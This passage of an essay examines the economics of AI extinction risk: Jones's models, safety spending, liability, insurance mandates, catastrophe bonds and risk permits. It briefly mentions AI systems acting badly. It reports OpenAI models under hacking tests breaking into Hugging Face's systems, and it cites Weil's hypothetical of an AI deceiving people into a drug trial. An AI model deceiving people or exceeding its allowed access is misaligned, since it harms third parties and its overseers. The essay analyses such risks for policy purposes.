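The first factor is the probability of survival, and the second is the utility of what survivors consume, starting from today's level *c₀*. Death has a utility of 0. One more year of AI adds *g* times a year's consumption but carries a probability *δ* of losing the value of being alive. The planner should therefore stop once a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* times a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States today at about $250,000 ($10 million spread over 40 years), or about six times average annual consumption.

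Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. The planner should then run it until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under *log utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so the value of a year of life rises slowly relative to consumption. It rises from six to ten times annual consumption only after consumption has grown by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or about one in three.

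Economists describe the curvature of utility with a number, *γ*. Log utility has a *γ* of 1. With a *γ* of 2, each doubling of consumption is worth half as much as the one before, and with a *γ* of 3 it is worth a quarter as much.

| *γ* | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

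When *γ* is above 1, utility has a ceiling. If *γ* is 2 and consumption today is 1, utility is 6 now and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Even unlimited wealth would therefore raise utility by only a sixth, which is too little to justify a large risk to life.

The log result is also sensitive to the annual risk. At 2 per cent, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so the planner should never start. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

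In his second model, the economy grows 2 per cent a year without AI, and adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. The table gives the largest risk worth taking. "Longer lives" means that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
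| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In slides from August 2025, Jones gives a limit of 2 per cent or less for a *γ* of 2 or 3, so the 4.9 per cent may be out of date. Longer lives have a much larger effect than any such revision would. Extra years of life don't lose value as a person gets more of them, in the way that extra televisions do. For an individual, a lower risk of dying from cancer can directly offset a higher risk of dying from AI.

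Discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption to 3.1 per cent if lifespans don't change and *γ* is 2, but raises it to 91 per cent if people live longer. The acceptable risk rises with longer lives because Jones adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In another of his examples, the same number of people are born each year, and doubling their lifespans would still justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

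Jones acknowledges that his models treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, which many would reject. The online post *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* reports that the acceptable risk falls from 30 to 8 per cent if the planner is averse to gambling with the size of the population. Another post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension*, adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent to the simpler model, which assumes no growth without AI. The best period of AI use fell from 37 years to 15 in the case where this change had the most effect.

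The curvature matters more than either change, and evidence about it fits poorly with Jones's analysis. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised the problem in slides on the second paper (Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*). Studies find that when income rises by 1 per cent, the VSL rises by about 0.5 to 1 per cent. In Jones's framework, this implies a *γ* of about 0.3 to 0.8. With a *γ* of 2, doubling someone's income would more than quadruple the VSL.

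In the simpler model, the best choice for any *γ* from 0.3 to 0.8 is to run AI forever, even though this makes extinction practically certain. The value of a year of life never reaches ten times consumption, so the planner never has a reason to stop. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, and it's more likely that studies of ordinary incomes are a poor guide to how people would value a fiftyfold rise in consumption. In that case, the studies don't support a *γ* of 2 either, and Jones's caution rests mostly on economists' usual practice and on how unattractive the alternative is.

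### How much to spend on safety

The second paper starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar effort might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't claim that 4 per cent was the right amount. A model he built with two colleagues in 2020 suggested that avoiding the pandemic would have been worth 28 per cent of GDP.

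His formula for the best share of GDP to spend, *s*, is

*s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V*

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, *δ* is now the total risk of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With a VSL of $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year, *V* is about 180. Jones considers 0.01 a low value for *η* and 1 per cent a reasonable value for *δ*, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 per cent.

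In the full model, spending becomes less effective as it rises. The baseline assumes that the danger comes after ten years and that spending can remove at most half of the 1 per cent risk. Spending one year's GDP would achieve half of this maximum reduction, lowering the risk to 0.75 per cent. In the model, optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent. If the value of a statistical life is only $5 million, optimal spending falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9 per cent.

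Because nobody knows these inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations. He drew the risk evenly from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable share from 0 to 100 per cent, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million and the time available from 5 to 20 years. He also varied how well the spending works. The table also includes two other sets of simulations, one that counts a future generation as large as today's population and one with risks of up to 10 per cent.

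| Simulations | Average best spending | Best to spend nothing | Best to spend at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation also counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Results vary widely around the average. In a third of the first set, the best plan is to spend nothing, because the risk is tiny or spending would barely reduce it.

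The recommended shares also look too high by the paper's own standard. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years' income, or about $88,000 a person at $56,000 a year. This spending cuts the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The formula seems to count the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of just one. Including the other nine years' cost divides *V* by ten, which reduces the best baseline spending to zero and would give zero in many more of the simulations.

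Large spending can still be justified, but it needs stronger assumptions. Under the baseline model with the full cost included, spending should still be about 8 per cent of GDP a year if the risk is 5 per cent, and about 5 per cent of GDP if the risk is 1 per cent and the model counts one future generation. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Lashkari doubts such estimates because question wording and respondents' biases may affect them.

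The August 2025 slides repeat the formula and the simulation results. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones still recommended at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. The rough formula supports only about 0.18 per cent of GDP a year, or roughly $56 billion, once it includes ten years of costs.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future. They think a democratic government should not base this spending on the interests of all future generations, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, an online summary of a model by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, a rational person would spend enormous sums to reduce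 the risk of extinction and would sometimes prefer not to develop AI at all.

### What governments pay to prevent extinction

The response to Covid-19 may be a poor guide to what people would pay to prevent extinction. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Work that prevents extinction protects every country, including those that contribute nothing.

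Asteroids are a closer comparison. Chevalier estimates that American spending on asteroid defence, about $3 billion at most, halved the yearly risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would devastate the country. Over ten years, this reduces the risk to each of 340 million people by 12 in a million, saving about 4,100 expected lives. The implied value of a life is about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for someone ten years from now.

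Her calculation treats an asteroid large enough to destroy a city as if it would kill everyone in the United States. Counting only asteroids that could end civilisation raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below the usual VSL. In a 2023 survey, 60 per cent of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority, so public indifference doesn't explain the gap.

Perhaps people think extinction is less bad than the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier also suggests that they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or that countries may leave the work to each other. In the last two cases, the low price results from a mistake or a failure to cooperate, and governments shouldn't copy it.

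### Large risks, unequal incomes and other harms

Researchers measure the VSL from small risks to individuals, so multiplying it by a large risk can greatly overstate what a person would give up to avoid that risk. A person with Jones's utility function and a *γ* of 2 would give up 5.7 per cent of her consumption for the rest of her life to avoid a 1 per cent risk of immediate death. Multiplication gives a similar figure, 6 per cent. She would give up 75 per cent to avoid a 50 per cent risk, but multiplication gives 300 per cent, which is impossible.

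The amount she would demand to accept a risk also differs. She would accept a 1 per cent risk in exchange for 6.5 per cent more consumption. But no amount of money would persuade her to accept a risk above one in seven, because her utility is 6 and cannot rise above 7. So even in a standard economic model, money cannot compensate for some harms.

The VSL also depends on income. Chevalier notes that European estimates are about half as large as American ones. If a company used local values, a $5 million filter that prevents one death might be worthwhile in a rich country but not in a poor one, where the VSL might be $1 million. Economists can avoid this by using one value for everybody, as American agencies do within the United States. Doing so is a decision to treat people equally, and it can't be derived from data on what they would pay.

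Lashkari lists possible AI catastrophes that need not kill anyone, such as mass unemployment, a few people gaining most economic and political power, or the loss of meaningful work. The value of a statistical life (VSL) can't measure these harms. Economists could ask people what they would pay to avoid them, but the answers would depend on how much money people have. A lasting loss of political power might also affect people who are not yet born.

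He also suggests planning for the worst plausible probability, as maximin does. This would favour more safety spending if only the size of the risk were uncertain. But if safety spending might also achieve nothing, the worst case is a large risk that money can't reduce, and the best choice under maximin is to spend nothing. To get a cautious policy from this rule, a decision-maker would first have to establish that some safety measure works.

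### When expected losses have no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman raised a more basic difficulty in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" shows that the expected value of protection against disaster can be infinite when the probabilities have a *heavy tail*, meaning that they fall slowly as outcomes get worse.

With a *γ* of 2, an extra dollar is worth 4 times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 16 times as much after a second halving. If each further halving is at least a quarter as likely as the one before, the rising value of a dollar offsets the falling probability at every step, so the expected value of a dollar saved for the worst cases has no limit. Weitzman showed that tails this heavy can arise when people have to learn how variable the future is from limited data, which can't rule out extreme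 swings.

Taken literally, the theorem would justify giving up almost everything today for a little more protection. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that it implies people would pay unlimited sums to avoid tiny chances of ruin, which they don't. The infinity also disappears if a disaster can destroy only a finite amount. In Jones's models, life today has a utility of 6 and extinction a utility of 0, so the loss can't exceed 6.

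Weitzman accepted that such a limit makes the answer finite. But the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is set, and studies of dangerous jobs or safer cars provide little evidence about that. The money value of a disaster that could end civilisation is therefore closer to an assumption than a measurement. The problem is smaller for a filter that prevents ordinary fraud, because companies and insurers have records of what fraud costs.

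### Who gains and who is harmed

Jones's models have one representative person, who both enjoys the growth and bears the risk. In reality, the owners of an AI company may receive large profits while strangers suffer attacks. Suppose a release is worth $100 million to its customers and costs the victims of attacks $80 million. Cost-benefit analysis counts this as a net gain of $20 million because the customers could compensate the victims in full and still be better off, but it does not require them to do so.

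Economists often answer that a government can compensate losers separately, and that people who lose from one policy will gain from another. This answer is reasonable for many small policies, but it is weak if the same people lose repeatedly, and it fails for anyone who dies.

People who face the same risk may disagree about whether it is worth taking. Jones notes that extra consumption is worth more to poor people, so they may accept more risk for rapid growth than rich people would, a difference that a single average value hides. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, observes that nobody is slowing AI down, because its economic value is too high. If that value is what customers and investors will pay, it leaves out people who would be harmed but buy nothing.

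### Taboo trade-offs

Many people object to putting a price on life at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls trading something sacred for money a *taboo trade-off*. A *tragic trade-off* is a choice between two sacred things, such as one life and another. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and four colleagues tested how people react to both.

In one experiment, participants judged ordinary purchases, such as paying someone to clean a house, and proposals to allow trade in things such as human organs, votes and adoption rights. The proposals provoked moral outrage. Participants were angry, thought badly of anyone who would allow the trade, and wanted to punish or avoid such people.

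In another experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. Some read that the transplant would cost $1 million, which the hospital could spend on equipment and doctors' salaries instead. Others read that a second sick boy needed the only available liver. The researchers also varied the administrator's choice, and whether he found it easy and decided quickly or found it hard and thought for a long time.

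Participants thought better of an administrator who took his time choosing which of two boys to save, but worse of one who hesitated between saving Johnny and keeping the money, even if he went on to save Johnny. They judged him most harshly when he thought for a long time and then kept the money. Participants who had read about the choice between Johnny and money were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign, perhaps because merely considering the exchange made them need to show that they were decent people.

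A company that carefully calculates how many deaths a release may cause could therefore attract more anger than one that never does the calculation. This gives executives a reason to keep the prices they put on harm vague or secret, which removes the main advantage of having them. The experiments don't show that pricing is wrong, because people can be outraged by a policy that saves lives, but they don't show that the outrage is a mistake either.

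Economists can reply that the hospital's $1 million might have saved other patients. If the administrator named those patients, he would be choosing between lives, and people would probably respect him for thinking it over. A company could likewise explain that it rejected one safeguard because the same money would prevent more deaths elsewhere, but not if the savings go to its shareholders. People who react angrily are then noticing that shareholders keep the money while others bear the risk, which the calculation leaves out.

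## Making developers pay for risk and letting it be traded

When a decision imposes a cost on people who had no part in it, economists call that cost an *externality*. When criminals misuse a released model, their victims suffer losses that don't appear in the developer's accounts. Testing a model can also impose costs on outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for shared defences, and OpenAI had not agreed.

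The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates a risk pay for it. Suppose the company in the example would earn $50 million a year from open release (A), $40 million from monitored and filtered release (B) and $15 million from release to vetted users (C). The table uses the expected money losses from attacks when *p* is 0.2.

| $ million a year | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit if others bear the damage | 50 | 40 | 15 |
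| Expected damage | 22.4 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Profit if the company pays for the damage | 27.6 | 30.4 | 13.4 |

The company chooses A if others bear the damage and B if it has to pay for it, so nobody needs to order it to install filters. But the charge covers only harms that somebody has valued in money, so it leaves out the privacy that users lose under B.

### What someone has to know

A government could make the company pay in several ways, and each requires different knowledge.

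| Instrument | What someone must know | Who must know it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tax | The expected harm from each release | A tax authority, before the release |
| Liability | Who caused a harm and how large it was | A court, after the harm |
| Insurance | A premium that covers the expected claims | An insurer, before the release |
| Tradable permits | A unit of risk, and how many units each release uses | A regulator, before the release |

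If the tax authority thought *p* was 0.05, it would charge $11.6 million for A and $5.4 million for B. The company would go back to A, because A would leave it $38.4 million and B only $34.6 million. Liability avoids this mistake because the company pays for the damage that actually happens, which also gives it a reason to find out what *p* is. But liability depends on tracing the damage. If victims could prove only half of it, the company would expect to pay $11.2 million for A and $4.8 million for B, and would again choose A.

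In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil compares AI with climate change. He explains that scientists know fairly well how much a ton of carbon dioxide adds to climate risk, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular source of emissions, so a tax suits carbon. With AI, he expects the risk of each act to be hard to measure beforehand and most harms to be easier to trace afterwards, which favours liability.

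Weil wants *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful, just as people who use dynamite or keep tigers do. Under the usual rule, negligence, the victim must prove that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. After a car accident, for example, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Under this rule, a developer that had run all the standard tests would probably owe nothing to the victims of a scam that got around its safeguards, even if it had expected the safeguards to fail.

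Critics worry that strict liability would slow down useful innovation, because developers would pay for all the harm they cause but not receive all the benefit they create. Weil answers that governments can subsidise valuable research directly, which is more precise than letting developers harm third parties without paying for it. He accepts that liability can't cover every way a developer adds to risk. For example, if Meta published a model that helped its rivals catch up, and OpenAI hurried in response and its next system caused an accident, no court would make Meta pay for having increased the risk.

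### Firms that cannot pay

Liability also fails when the harm exceeds the firm's assets, which makes the firm what lawyers call *judgment-proof*. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $200 billion loss. Removing that risk is worth $200 million a year to society. A firm with $10 billion in assets can't lose more than $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. It would refuse to spend $50 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard would be worth four times its cost to society. It would also gain nothing from a measure that halved the size of the catastrophe, because a $100 billion loss would bankrupt it too.

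*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examined whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers cover for any company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could easily pay. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. It was unclear whether OpenAI could, because it had a high valuation but large losses. Trout concluded that other problems distort developers' decisions more than a limited ability to pay does: developers race for market share, underinvest in safety research that rivals can copy, and tend to have overconfident founders. He doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. That may be true, but a $200 billion loss would threaten even much larger firms.

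### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes to solve the insolvency problem by charging for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug, can't find enough volunteers honestly and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so the court awards each participant $20 million in *punitive damages*, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

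This award is large enough only if every such use of AI leads to a smaller accident. If one in 20 does, the developer expects to pay $100 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The court would have to award $40 billion for the developer to expect to pay the full $2 billion.

Weil accepts in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the number of near misses limits how much harm punitive damages can cover. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with ten, only ten times that amount. The firm with $10 billion needs to face another $190 million a year in expected damages. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, it has one about every ten years, and an award of $1.9 billion each time is enough. If there are only ten, the award has to be $19 billion, which the firm can't pay.

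American law is another obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial example, they are 200 times larger. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that juries' estimates of catastrophic risk would be erratic, and that developers might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how a system failed.

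Weil's reply is convincing about the estimate, but a developer that expects a $2 billion award against it has a strong reason to hide near misses. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports a similar problem after cyberattacks, when insurers sometimes provided lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked firm, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Punitive damages for near misses would therefore have to come with a legal duty to report such events.

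### Fees paid before training

Under Trout's 2024 proposal, developers would pay the government a fee in advance for each training run above a certain size, and the government would cover catastrophes too large for private insurers. Officials would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would be surveyed regularly to estimate their probabilities. If the experts estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200 billion loss, the fee would be $200 million, which is the expected loss. A firm with $10 billion could pay that fee, but it could not cover the loss itself.

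Developers would gain by understating the risk. To encourage honesty, Trout would reward the people surveyed using a method called the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and people earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group expects 15 per cent of its members to put the risk above 1 in 1,000 but 30 per cent do, those 30 per cent earn a reward. The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high therefore expects that answer to be more common than the group predicts, and expects to earn most by giving it.

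Experts profit from honesty only if they expect most of the others to be honest. Trout would therefore choose mainly independent experts, fine developers that collude and perhaps ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The method compares experts' answers with each other rather than with actual outcomes, so experts can still be rewarded for an honest mistake they share. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

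The fee might also repeat a fault that Trout finds in the indemnity fee American nuclear operators paid the government. That fee depended on a plant's maximum power, so running the plant more carefully did not reduce it. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Unless the fee also depends on each developer's safeguards, it will discourage developers from training large models but not from being careless.

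He would spend some of the revenue on safety research that developers help to choose. Under *quadratic financing*, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would receive $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each, but only $4 million if one developer gave the full $4 million. This favours research that benefits the whole industry, which no single developer has enough reason to fund.

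### A narrow insurance mandate

A government could instead require developers to buy insurance, so that the insurer also loses money if a catastrophe happens. But people take less care when somebody else will pay, a problem called *moral hazard*. A mandate therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's checks reduce risk by more than the insurance increases it.

Insurers have a mixed record of reducing risk. Car insurers paid for crash-test ratings and lobbied for airbags. But according to CSIS, the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding good security. These insurers may have financed further attacks by refunding ransoms.

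Trout argued in 2025 that the result depends on the design of the mandate, and compared two versions.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most capable models |
| Risks | Mostly small and frequent ones, with many exclusions | Specific catastrophes that the insurer may not exclude |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
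| Who may insure | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own subsidiary | Only independent insurers with strong finances |

Trout expects the broad version to achieve little. Insurers would set rough premiums and wait to see what losses occurred, while the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. The narrow version would force somebody to study catastrophes, but few insurers would willingly offer more than about $500 million of cover. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, and, if they refuse, to make existing insurers set up a joint company. The American nuclear industry has both a mutual and a joint company. Members of a mutual pay for each other's disasters, which gives them a reason to inspect each other and share safety research.

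The mandate would do little to solve the insolvency problem directly. In the earlier example, $2 billion of cover raises the maximum combined loss for the firm and its insurer from $10 billion to $12 billion. Their expected loss rises from $10 million to $12 million a year, still far below $200 million. The case for the mandate therefore depends on whether the insurer would be good at finding and reducing risks.

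Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Trout points to nuclear insurers, who estimated in the 1970s that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000, and the insurers turned out to be roughly right. He adds that even crude premiums, based on the size of a developer's operations, would discourage it from expanding too fast. But crude premiums don't reward a developer for being safer than its rivals, and AI changes much faster than reactors did.

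A mutual might also protect its members at the public's expense. Trout answers that no single member would control the board, but the members might all want lenient rules. He also recognises that under negligence law, an insurer that covers the whole industry can profit from keeping standards low, because courts judge a developer against normal practice in its industry. Strict liability removes that incentive, so it would be a sensible condition for the mandate. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he says he did the research before he joined.

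### The insurance market in late 2026

Most large insurers have been preparing to stop covering AI risks. CSIS cites an April 2026 report in The Information that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. Insurers may not use all of these permissions. AIG, for example, obtained one but said it had no plans to use it. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for exclusions, mostly with standard wording that became available in January 2026. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of an accusation alone. In July, the body that writes the standard wording confirmed it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

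Insurers have several reasons to be cautious. They can't see how their customers use AI, and the losses so far range from 812 Canadian dollars, in a case about Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A flaw in one popular model could also harm thousands of customers at once, whereas insurance normally works because only a few customers have a loss in any given year.

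Insurance is available only in small amounts. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover, which is 0.15 per cent of the $200 billion loss in the example. Among specialist insurers, Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Developers also pass risk to their customers. Under its standard contract, OpenAI owes a business no more than the fees the business paid over the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims.

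Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry about AI is exaggerated. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as one did for cyberattacks. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. The scholars may well be right about ordinary losses, but private insurers offer such small amounts of cover that there is little reason to expect them to cover catastrophes.

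For those, CSIS suggests a government backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of nuclear operators. Private insurance would pay the first $500 million or so, an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. Weil opposes this model for AI because it helps victims but leaves the public with the largest risks. The example supports his objection. If five developers shared a $20 billion fund equally, the one that caused a $200 billion catastrophe would lose its $4 billion share. Even if it also had to repay the first $500 million, its expected loss would be $4.5 million a year, less than the $10 million it faces with no scheme. The other four would together lose $16 billion, which would at least give them a reason to monitor that developer.

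CSIS also wants governments to license independent organisations to check AI systems for insurers. The non-profit Fathom, which developed this idea, paid for the report. Weil warns that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, as banks chose and paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that the checkers would need a public licence and could not own shares in the companies they check. The checkers would still depend on those companies for fees, so it would be safer for the insurer or the licensing authority to choose them.

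### Catastrophe bonds

Investors might accept risks that insurers refuse. Insurers already use *catastrophe bonds* to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI:

1. The developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a yearly sum, called the coupon.
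3. If a specified event (the *trigger*) happens, the company uses the money to pay for the damage and the investors lose some or all of it.
4. If the event doesn't happen before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

Suppose investors lose everything, interest included, with a probability of 1 per cent, and could earn 4 per cent on a safe bond. An investor who cares only about the average return will ask for a yield *y* that satisfies

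*0.99 × (1 + y) = 1.04*

which gives about 5.05 per cent. The extra 1.05 percentage points are the price of the risk.

The money is set aside beforehand, so it is there even if the developer goes bankrupt. But the cover would be small. AI Frontiers estimates that five large developers paying about $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of it. Its proposal would raise the coupon for developers with poor safety practices, using a standard index of those practices that does not exist yet.

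A court ruling is an accurate trigger for payment, but it is slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment but may not match the harm. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids arguments about who was responsible, but it weakens each developer's reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers, so that a technical failure moves the money into *escrow*, an account that neither side can use, until a court confirms who is liable.

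*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes letting each developer write its own trigger and predicts that investors will demand a higher yield if the trigger is vague or too narrow. That seems right for a vague trigger, but a narrow one protects investors. If it cut their chance of losing everything from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, they would accept a yield of about 4.10 per cent instead of 5.05. A developer that had to issue bonds could therefore pay less, and look safer, by choosing an event that almost never happens. Developers who want protection for themselves have a reason to write a broad trigger, but if bonds are compulsory, a regulator should write it.

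### What a price can reveal

A bond's price reflects both the chance of a loss and investors' dislike of risk. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2 per cent a year but a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent, because investors charge extra for risks they don't understand. On those figures, reading a 12 per cent coupon as a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe would overestimate the chance sixfold. AI Frontiers also suggests that if bonds don't sell at plausible prices, the danger may be greater than developers assumed. But investors might stay away because the trigger is unclear, or because an AI catastrophe would reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time.

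Bonds are even less informative about the risk of extinction, because no one would be left to collect. Suppose human extinction has a 1 per cent probability and is the only event that can stop an AI bond from paying. Extinction would make a government bond just as worthless to its owner. An investor who counts only money he will be alive to spend would then ask for 5.05 per cent on both bonds, so the gap between their yields would be zero.

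Fear of extinction might still affect interest rates in general. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, which should push long-term rates up. People who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save, so a rise in rates wouldn't show which outcome investors expected.

MIT Sloan reports that the researchers Andrews and Farboodi instead found falling yields on long-term government and corporate bonds around the releases of new AI models. They interpret this as a sign that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption. Farboodi said the reason was unclear but that the market seemed to identify "some risk". That risk is probably not extinction, since growing fear of extinction should by itself have raised yields. But the fall doesn't show that the risk of extinction is small, because investors may not have thought about it or may have reacted more strongly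 to something else.

### Permits for risk

Under an emission-permit system, a regulator fixes the total amount of pollution and issues a permit for each ton. Firms that can cut pollution cheaply sell permits to firms that can't. Suppose a regulator used the same system to halve the expected damage from two AI developers, who each cause $10 million of it a year. Preventing $1 million of damage costs the first developer $100,000 and the second $800,000. If each has to prevent $5 million, together they spend $4.5 million. If they can trade, the first prevents all $10 million of its own damage for $1 million and sells its permits to the second. The total expected damage is the same, and the developers save $3.5 million.

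The regulator would have to measure the risk from each release, as it would for a tax, to decide how many permits the release needs. This is harder than measuring carbon emissions, because a ton of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted, while the damage a model adds depends on whether attackers already have an equally dangerous one. If permits covered only added damage, the first developer to release a model with a given level of danger would need all the permits for it and the next would need none, so each would want to go second.

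Different harms are also poor substitutes for each other. An expected loss of $1 million a year can come from a steady run of small frauds or from a 1 in 200,000 annual chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. If developers could use permits for small frauds to cover catastrophic risk, the chance of disaster would rise while the total expected loss stayed the same. Combining deaths or lost privacy with financial losses would also require an exchange rate that many people reject. A regulator could address both problems by creating separate markets for different kinds and sizes of harm. But there are only a few frontier developers, so each market would have few traders, and a rich developer might buy up permits to keep its rivals out.

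Trading can also concentrate risk on particular people. In the example, all the remaining $10 million of damage comes from the second developer's system. If criminals mainly use that system against small hospitals, those hospitals bear most of the risk. Carbon trading has less of this problem, because carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is released. The regulator could limit the risk to each group and allow trades only within those limits, though this would reduce the savings.

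Some people object that paying for a permit may make a developer feel entitled to cause harm, and that managers who would have hesitated to expose strangers to attacks may start to treat the risk as an ordinary expense. Defenders of permits reply that developers already impose much of this risk without paying anything, which is more permissive than requiring a permit. This is a good reply where the law would otherwise tolerate the risk, but not where permits would replace a ban or a duty to compensate victims. The regulator could let victims sue permit holders as before, and it could refuse to sell permits for some acts, such as releasing a model known to help amateurs build biological weapons.
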